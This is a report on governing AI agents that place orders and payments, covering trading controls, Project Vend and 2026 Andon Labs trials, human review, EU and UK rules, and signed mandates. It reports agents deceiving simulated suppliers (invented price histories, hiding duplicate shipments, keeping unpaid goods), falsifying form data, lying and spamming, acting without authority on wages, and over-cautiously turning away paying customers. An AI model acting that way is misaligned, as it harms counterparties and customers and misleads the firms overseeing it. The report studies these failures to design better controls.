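Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first time it had enforced its market access rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss. By July 2013, Knight had combined with GETCO, another trading company.

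Knight's router, unlike an AI agent, followed fixed instructions, and its failure was obvious afterwards. An agent might place a few hundred plausible orders, which would be harder to recognise as mistakes. The case is therefore strong evidence for automatic stops, but it is little help in working out how to catch poor judgement.

### What the trading rules require

The rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to American exchanges and similar markets. The SEC adopted it in 2010 and had not substantially changed it by 2025. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block:

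- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that would break rules that apply before an order enters the market

The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff who monitor them. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found this certificate inadequate. The rule lets the broker set each limit, so a broker could set limits too high to be useful and still formally comply.

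The European Union has more specific rules in its 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II) and in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. They cover algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition does not depend on the kind of software, so it would generally cover an AI agent that chose and placed an investment firm's trades.

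An investment firm must check the price, value and volume of each order before the order reaches the market. The firm must also limit how many messages it sends and how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches its limit, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The firm needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Before the firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

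The EU rules also require real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of an event. At its average speed, Knight would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time. Alerts are useful, but only a check before each order can keep the loss small for a system that fast.

Aldridge and Krawciw argue that trading limits restrict what an AI system may do but do not detect whether how it makes decisions has drifted since the firm tested it. A trading agent could gradually move from safe bonds to risky ones without placing an order above its size limit.

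Aldridge and Krawciw propose measuring how closely a system's decisions vary with the costs it faces, and raising an alarm when this differs from the level the firm measured in testing. They would also stop the system when signals inside the model indicate low confidence, since a model's reported confidence may be unreliable. They demonstrated their drift measure only on artificial data, so its value in a live business is uncertain, but the importer could easily try a simple version. If its agent chose the cheapest approved supplier for 80% of orders in testing and now does so for 40%, someone should find out why, even if every order is within its limits.

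The trading rules apply to financial firms, so the importer has no legal duty to follow them when it buys medicines. It could still copy the best parts, especially a check before each order and a stop that only a named person can lift.

### Project Vend

Few businesses publish their agents' ordering mistakes, so the most detailed accounts come from experiments with small shops. Anthropic ran the best-known experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran an office vending machine and lost money on metal cubes and discounts.

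Claude made other basic errors in the first phase. It turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to The Decoder. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* reports that it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It did refuse requests for sensitive products. The main problem was that it sold products too cheaply. A spending limit would have done little about that, so a shop that loses money on every sale also needs a minimum price.

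The second phase is more useful for comparing controls. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with new instructions and better tools. It could now always see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared.

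Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager.

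This is good evidence that adding a second agent as an approver does not provide real separation of duties when it shares the first one's weaknesses. Anthropic pointed out that both agents ran on the same model. It had more success with a separate agent for custom clothing and gifts, partly because that agent's job was clearly different from the first one's.

Both agents also failed to notice that a contract was illegal. An employee asked to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, and the agents proposed to guarantee $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference. Another employee then told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.

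No ordinary spending limit would have blocked the onion contract, because its stated value was only $260. But the shop's possible loss had no limit. If onions had reached $2 a pound, the shop would have owed $1.35 on each of 400 pounds, or $540. A firm therefore needs to limit the types of contract an agent can make as well as the amounts. In another incident, the shopkeeper began to negotiate a wage with an employee who had reported shoplifting, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

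Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to manipulate the system. The system's heavy losses there, and an order for live fish that Gardhouse and colleagues mention, suggest that the improvement depended partly on who the customers were. The later results in Anthropic's offices also look better because staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

### The trials of 2026

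In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses, giving an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco (Business Today, 2026). Luna chose the products, set the prices and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one early mistake in its title. Business Today called the shop "reportedly profitable" in April, but Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a local news report from September, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The later account is probably more reliable, since a shop's first weeks can be misleading.

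Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April. Baristas prepared the food, while Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, ordered supplies and managed the business. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was setup cost, but Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it did not order bread in time.

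Other purchases showed a poor understanding of the café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. A reasonable spending limit would not have stopped any of these orders, but a buyer who had seen the kitchen would have rejected the eggs.

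Andon Labs suspected that Mona's memory was part of the problem. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and once an old order fell outside that limit, Mona could no longer take it into account. Such an agent can place the same order repeatedly, with the same effect as deliberate splitting. Luna had a similar lapse in August. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. A firm should therefore keep orders and policies in records that the agent has to check before it acts.

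The newest trial, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, used stronger models but online businesses instead of shops with stock. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses and that all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and its agent could create sub-agents.

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales across five businesses | Notable behaviour |
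|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | Spent little on advertising and made 21 requests for human help |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | Sold steadily but spent heavily on advertising |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | Twice entered false birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not have |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the total loss was $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. The largest loss was $503, at a business that printed funeral programmes, so no agent came close to losing its full $1,000. The three-day test was too short to judge whether a new business could succeed, and ranking by profit favoured the model that did least. Astra read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers it could have served. An overly cautious agent can also lose a firm money through missed sales, which are easier to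 overlook than bad purchases.

A smaller trial shows both the use and the limits of a fixed budget. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand a phone app business, with $250 in a bank account and a $100 payment card. The agent brought in no revenue, and its cash fell by only $99.50. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, presumably because it included costs that did not come out of those funds. It also found that the agent had lied and sent spam, which could damage a firm's reputation while spending almost no cash.

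### Better models and better procedures

Project Vend cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together. Anthropic lists mandatory procedures among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

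A simulated shop allows a clearer comparison of models because each one gets the same task. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model started with $500 and ran a vending machine for one simulated year. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. The choice of model matters, but a newer one does not always earn more. Opus 5.5 finished with less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

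Andon Labs found that all three models deceived their suppliers, so these profits are no guarantee of good conduct. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The suppliers were simulated, but a real medicines supplier that discovered such behaviour might well stop dealing with the importer.

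Better models seem to have made agents more competent at finding products, setting prices and completing sales, while procedures have prevented mistakes that competence alone did not. When both failed, the total budget kept the losses small. But no spending limit will catch an agent that keeps goods without paying for them, because it spends less than it should. The importer would need someone outside the agent's control to compare what arrived in the warehouse with what the firm paid for.

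## When human review gives control and when it does not

A spending limit can block an order that costs too much, but someone still has to notice that a café without a stove does not need 120 eggs. Firms usually give that job to a human reviewer, who examines what an agent proposes or has done. Regulators rely on reviewers too. The FDA, for example, told Purolea to have an authorised person clear any AI output. A reviewer gives the firm control only if she sees the agent's action in time, understands it and can refuse or reverse it.

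### Three forms of review

The strictest form of human review is approval before each act, which regulators often call a "human in the loop". The agent prepares an order, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Under monitoring, the agent acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. In sample review, a person examines some of the agent's acts afterwards. Utah's acne pilot starts with approval before each act and ends with sample review.

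Only approval can prevent the first bad order. Monitoring limits how many more follow, and reviewing samples shows how often the agent makes mistakes. Each form of review makes different demands on the reviewer.

| Form | Information | Competence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each act | The order, plus the stock and sales figures behind it | Could have placed the order herself | Several minutes an order, while the order waits | To refuse, even if a delivery is late |
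| Monitoring with power to stop | Live totals and alerts that stand out | Can tell a fault from a busy day | Constant attention | To stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Sample review afterwards | Full records, plus outside evidence such as a count of the goods | Can recognise a plausible mistake | Several minutes an order, but at any hour | To reverse orders where possible and have the agent changed |

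*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), says oversight is meaningful only if people have the incentive to intervene, as well as the ability and authority. A buyer whose bonus depends on full shelves, for example, loses money when she holds up an order and gets no credit for preventing a mistake. The FSB, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and having people other than a system's designers monitor it.

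Staff can lose competence once an agent takes over their work. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. They propose measuring staff's competence before automation, then requiring regular exercises on realistic cases and a minimum amount of practice. The medicines importer could let its buyers place one order in ten themselves. It would lose some of the savings, but its buyers would be able to take over when the agent stops.

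### What one reviewer can do in a day

Suppose the importer's agent now prepares 600 purchase orders a day. A careful reviewer needs about six minutes to compare each order with stock and recent sales and to check the price and supplier. Reviewing them all would take about 60 hours, a full day's work for seven or eight people. One person working eight hours without a break has 48 seconds per order, which is enough to check that the total looks normal but not to establish whether the importer needs the goods.

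She could instead pick 50 orders at random after the agent has placed them and give each one its six minutes, which takes five hours. If 2% of all orders are wrong, the chance that her sample contains at least one wrong order is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

On more than a third of days, she would find no errors in the sample even though about 12 of the 600 orders were wrong. To raise the chance of finding at least one to 95%, she would have to review about 150 orders, which takes 15 hours. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she misses three in ten, the 64% chance falls to about 51%.

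Sampling works much better over a longer period. After five days she has reviewed 250 orders, and the chance that none of them was wrong is less than 1%, so she will soon know that the agent has a problem and roughly how large it is. But on an average day she finds only one of the 12 wrong orders, and the other 11 go to suppliers.

A single reviewer could approve the 30 riskiest orders in advance, such as those from new suppliers or for unusually large amounts, and spend the other five hours checking a random sample of 50. The purchasing system, rather than the agent, should choose the 30, because an agent that has misunderstood an order can't reliably judge whether it needs review. The random sample should cover routine orders, since unexpected errors are likely to be among them.

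Some errors look harmless until someone compares many cases. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product and settled about four in five cases the same day. The agents' reference documents still contained an outdated policy, so the agents required extra checks for customers who no longer needed them. Internal auditors found the problem, but a reviewer approving one case at a time would probably have seen only a cautious decision backed by a written policy.

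### When reviewers trust the agent too much

More time does not help a reviewer who assumes that the agent is right. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it affects both monitoring and approval.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how well people monitor a system with an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some also had a computer aid that pointed out events they should respond to. The aid was usually right but failed to report a few events that the gauges showed clearly. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, while students who had only the gauges responded to 97%. A manager who watches an agent through automatic alerts may similarly stop looking for anything the alerts leave out.

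Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested a task closer to approval in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
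|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

Training in AI may not stop reviewers from relying on wrong advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice throughout.

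People and AI together can also do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that they did so on average. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, so a firm should assign reviewers to the errors they can recognise more reliably than the agent can.

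None of these experiments involved purchase orders, and most participants worked for about an hour on an unfamiliar system. A buyer who has used an agent for a year may have learned where it goes wrong, but she may also have stopped reading the orders after seeing 10,000 correct ones in a row. The experiments show that over-reliance is common among skilled people, but we can't use them to reliably estimate how many bad orders a particular buyer would miss.

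The importer can measure that by adding 20 deliberately wrong orders to the queue over a month, blocked from reaching any supplier, and counting how many the reviewer refuses. If she refuses 12, she is catching about 60% of such errors. The FSB suggests looking for staff who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends, but approval rates are hard to interpret alone, because when 2% of orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer still approves 588 out of 600.

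Another remedy is to have the reviewer write down her own order before she sees the agent's proposal. This makes her think about the stock first, but it takes longer, so it suits the 30 riskiest orders better than all 600.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who has 48 seconds for each order still puts her name to every one, so when a bad order gets through, the firm can point to her approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

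One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone hides the role of the automation, which had left them out of practice and then suddenly gave them control.

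The aftermath of a fatal crash in Arizona fits the idea only in part. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little to prevent drivers from losing attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver could have braked, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do.

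A purchasing manager is in a similar position if she has to approve 600 orders a day, cannot see the stock figures and needs her director's permission to stop the agent. Her approval gives the firm little control over the agent, although the firm can blame her if something goes wrong. The firm could find this out beforehand by asking when she last refused an order and what happened to her afterwards.

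### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the firm that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Guda and colleagues explain that the required oversight increases with the system's autonomy.

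Article 26 requires the deploying firm to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The firm must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each act, so a firm may choose monitoring instead. Neither limits how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the job, but a firm could give a trained manager a stop button and 600 orders a day to oversee without clearly breaking either article.

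Few of the agents that trade goods or move money fall under these rules, because most are not high-risk. In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Preparing customs data or trading shares does not by itself put an agent on the list. An agent that assesses whether a company can repay a loan is also outside the credit category.

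The duties in both articles are also not yet in force. In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people.

In April 2026, American bank supervisors revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Guda and colleagues report that the new version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues still use SR 26-2 as a reference point for governing agents. A bank may sensibly borrow the guidance's principles, but following them may not satisfy a supervisor.

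### Officials' doubts about the human in the loop

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). Breeden was discussing agents that make payments and trade in financial markets, and suggested that these agents may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. For trading, the rules might include a switch that limits or stops activity across a whole market when faulty AI models cause a collapse.

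Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. A month earlier, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Accountability alone cannot stop a bad payment, but it gives managers a reason to build controls that can.

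The FSB's June draft accepted that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI, with people still accountable for the result. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* linked this to the limits of human review at scale. An AI monitor could read all 600 of the importer's orders, but it may miss the same problems as the purchasing agent, so it should only add orders to the list a person examines, not remove any.

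The final FSB guidance, published on 15 October, put more weight on human oversight. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it asks for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is compatible with Breeden's speech, because a firm can stop reviewing every action and still require approval for some.

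Approval makes most sense for acts the firm cannot undo. Monitoring and sample reviews can limit later damage, but they cannot recover money from a fraudster or bring back medicine a patient has taken. The FSB's draft suggested having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggested keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to send the money.

A rough calculation shows when a review is worth its cost. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends six minutes on each review, which therefore costs $6. If 2% of the agent's actions are wrong and she catches 60% of those, a review prevents an error 1.2% of the time. It pays for itself if an error would cost more than $6 ÷ 0.012, or $500. Reviewing an order that the importer could cancel for $50 saves 60 cents on average, a tenth of the review's cost, while reviewing a $50,000 payment that the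 importer could never recover saves $600 on average.

The calculation leaves out the harm caused by delay, which can be enough to rule out human review. Nobody can approve share trades that happen in thousandths of a second, so a trading firm has to depend on limits and automatic stops. A pharmacy may also need an urgent medicine before an absent reviewer returns. For a business like the importer's, though, few payments are too urgent to wait six minutes, and a second trained approver could cover absences.

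### When compliant agents break a rule together

A reviewer who checks one decision at a time can miss a breach that appears only in the combined result of many decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give an example from lending. Their agents estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, then subtract a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Estimates for applicants with little credit history ("thin-file" applicants) are more uncertain, so the agents subtract more from them.

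Take two applicants who are equally likely to repay. An agent gives both an estimate of 0.70, sets the pass mark at 0.60 and subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty:

| Applicant | Estimate | Uncertainty | Margin subtracted | Final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.61 | Approve |
| Thin file | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.505 | Refuse |

Suppose a bank's lending agent passes a check that it treats applicants with the same final score alike. Across thousands of applications, the bank may still approve a far smaller share of applicants with little credit history than of others who are no more likely to repay. If the bank has a rule limiting the difference in approval rates, the bank can break that rule even when every agent passes its own check.

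De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such agents, which became more cautious in response to shared information about losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The limit was 5, but no agent failed its own check. In a second version, a monitor measured the gap across all the agents and restricted some of them whenever the gap exceeded the limit. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

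The simulation shows that such a breach is possible, but not how often one would happen in a real bank. The researchers programmed the agents to grow more cautious, so the gap was bound to widen, and they gave the monitor perfect information about it. A single agent with the same safety margin would also treat the two groups differently. The main fault is that the check tests for consistency instead of the results the rule covers.

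Other breaches need several agents. One of the importer's agents might be allowed to add suppliers to an approved list after checking their documents, a second to order from anyone on the list, and a third to pay deposits on those orders. The importer also has a rule that a person must approve the first payment to any new supplier. A fraudster with forged documents could join the list at 10.00, receive an order at 10.05 and have a deposit by 10.10. Each agent would have stayed within its permissions, but together they would have broken the rule. The importer should get its bank or payment system to block first payments until a person approves them.

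Firms can also watch how the overall mix of decisions changes. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a score that compares the decisions a group of agents makes with those the firm expected:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a second simulation, the score gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited acts. But most of that advantage came from the simulation's design, which made harmless decisions shift for 70 steps before prohibited ones increased. The score would also miss a problem that was present from the start, because the firm's expectations would already include it.

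Someone in the firm has to answer for the combined result. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues make the staff who run the business responsible for the agents and for what happens to customers. Under their proposal, risk and compliance staff would challenge the business staff, internal auditors would test the controls, and the board and senior managers would keep overall accountability. The chief risk officer or the board's risk committee would be responsible for monitoring the agents as a group.

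This could lead two managers to blame each other. The head of lending could say that the risk officer should have spotted the gap, and the risk officer could say that lending created it. It seems best to make the head of lending answer for the gap, because that person can change all the lending agents together. The risk officer would answer for any failure to detect it. At the importer, the director in charge of both purchasing and payments would have the head of lending's role. A manager who controls only one of the three agents could not have prevented the fraud, so holding that manager responsible would put another person in the crumple zone.

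No manager can answer for what agents at different firms do together, so that responsibility falls to regulators. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined the risk from agents' combined behaviour in its November assessment of financial stability.

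## Proving what an agent was allowed to do

A firm must establish what happened before it can hold the right manager responsible for a bad payment. The bank, the supplier and the company that runs the agent may each have an accurate record of their own part without anyone being able to show whether the agent had permission to pay.

### One disputed payment

Suppose the medicines importer is running short of its antibiotic. At 9.00 on Monday the purchasing manager tells her purchasing agent to find a supplier that can deliver 400 packs by Friday, but not to order yet. The agent passes the job to a search agent run by a software company, but leaves out the instruction not to order. The search agent places an order through a supplier login that the manager set up months ago. At 9.40 the purchasing agent sees an accepted order with a deposit due and pays $4,800, just under its limit for a single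 payment. On Tuesday the manager asks for the money back, and the supplier refuses.

The supplier can show a valid order, the bank can show the correct password, and the software company can show that the request it received contained no restriction. All three are right, but someone still has to prove five facts to settle the dispute.

| Fact | Record that would prove it | What the importer has on Tuesday |
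|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | A separate login or key for each agent | One login, in the manager's name |
| For whom it acted | A link from the agent to the importer and to the manager who set the task | The bank's record that "the manager" paid |
| Under what mandate | The task and its limits as they stood at 9.40 | A chat message in the purchasing agent's history |
| On what information | Copies of the quotes, stock figures and messages that the agents used | A supplier's web page that has since changed |
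| Who could have stopped it | A list of people able to block the payment, and the time of any alert | Nothing |

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which a shopper asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a customer authorise an app once and then gives the app an access token for later visits. The shopper may have approved the token weeks ago, and it still works at the checkout. The shop cannot see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that provides the agent.

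### Separate identities and least privilege

The importer should start by giving every agent its own identity, as it does for employees. If three agents share the manager's login, the bank records their payments under her name, along with her own. She cannot easily prove that she did not make a payment, and the bank cannot suspend one agent without locking her out too.

Each agent's identity should also give it only the access its task needs, a principle security specialists call least privilege. The search agent needed to read suppliers' prices, so a login that could not place orders would have made its mistake harmless. Limiting access is better than any record because it prevents the dispute.

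Firms find it hard to prove what an agent was allowed to do. Guda and colleagues report that the lender's access system had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ran on general accounts with far more access than they needed. The system was designed on the assumption that every account belonged to an employee with a job description. Access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify. An auditor will treat such permissions as a control failure even if nobody has misused them.

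The technology for identifying agents is improving quickly, and Blycha and colleagues list products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID that manage agents' credentials. But identifying an agent does not show whether the manager herself had the power to approve the purchase.

### Signed mandates and tamper-evident logs

A mandate is a record of what an agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when. The manager's mandate could have read: "Find suppliers for 400 packs. No orders. No payments. Expires at 17.00 on Monday." To sign it digitally, she has her device use a secret key to compute a code from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the text, and the check will fail if someone has deleted "No orders".

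The signature proves that somebody with the key signed those words, but the manager may not have read them, or a colleague may have borrowed her device.

Someone also has to turn ordinary language into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. Fortune's article suggests that the agent's provider do this and get the user's approval of the limits before the agent starts. For the shirt, the limits might be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no transfer of purchasing power to another agent. The importer's supplier and bank would then have to check the mandate before accepting an order or a payment, which few suppliers or banks can do today.

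A log records what the agent did afterwards. It is tamper-evident if an outsider can detect later changes. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, computed from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 600, fingerprint 40 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The importer should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, every hour. If someone rewrites the log, it will not match the fingerprints the auditor holds.

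Banks want something similar for their own agents. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) calls for controls that work at the moment an agent acts, and for complete, tamper-evident records.

### When one agent calls another

The importer's restriction was lost when one agent passed the task to another. Guda and colleagues encountered a related problem when one agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results. Nobody could say clearly which agent had made the decision. The system logged the agents' use of software tools, but internal auditors could not match those logs to customers' cases.

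The usual software for building agents produced logs that were good enough for finding bugs, but no record of the evidence behind each decision, so Guda and colleagues had to build that themselves. They concluded that the messages between agents were the most important thing to record, more important than each model's inputs and outputs. At the importer, an investigator would find the missing words in the handover message.

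It would also help if the importer created a case number when the manager gave the instruction at 9.00, and attached it to every message, order and payment that followed. Case numbers are cheap and probably more useful than a sophisticated log without them, but they work only if the software company and the supplier keep the number in their records. If either replaces it, an investigator again has several incomplete histories.

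US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Fortune, the bill would generally require agents with authority to act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase.

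### How Google's payment protocol records a purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to build such a chain for purchases. In the design that Google announced in September 2025, a purchase with the buyer present has four steps:

1. The buyer tells the agent what she wants, and the agent records the request in an intent mandate.
2. The seller makes up a basket with the exact items, price and delivery terms, and signs it as an offer.
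3. The buyer checks the basket and signs it, which turns it into a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate links the basket to a means of payment. It also tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

If the buyer will be absent, she signs the intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can complete the basket without her once the conditions are met.

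The protocol would probably have helped the importer. The manager never signed a basket or a mandate to buy, so a supplier that required either would have refused the order.

A signed mandate helps less when the agent follows it but the mandate is badly written. Suppose the manager signs one for 400 packs of the antibiotic, under $20,000, by Friday. The agent buys tablets, but the pharmacies wanted the liquid form for children. Every signature is valid, and the basket matches the mandate. Fortune's article pointed out in August 2026 that the protocol's records can show what information each participant received but don't help with the unwanted purchase. The record proves that the manager forgot to specify the liquid. Whether the importer, the supplier or the software company should pay for 400 packs of useless tablets depends on law and contracts.

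The payments industry has not settled this either. In TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, JPMorgan's head of merchant services asked what happens if an agent hallucinates and buys something nobody requested. He thought it unclear who would have to correct the mistake.

### Who bears an unauthorised payment

The law on unauthorised payments assumes that a person made the payment, either the customer or somebody else. An agent that has the customer's login but ignores her instructions fits neither category well. The rules also differ between consumer and business accounts.

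| Account | General rule | If the customer gave an agent the login |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer | Regulation E limits the loss to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or password within two business days | The customer probably bears the loss until she tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission |
| US business | Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank may treat a payment as the customer's if it followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The business usually bears the loss |
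| UK consumer | The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the bank to refund unauthorised payments, less up to £35, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | Unclear |
| UK business | The same regulations apply, but a bank and a larger business can agree to drop several of the protections | The contract largely decides |

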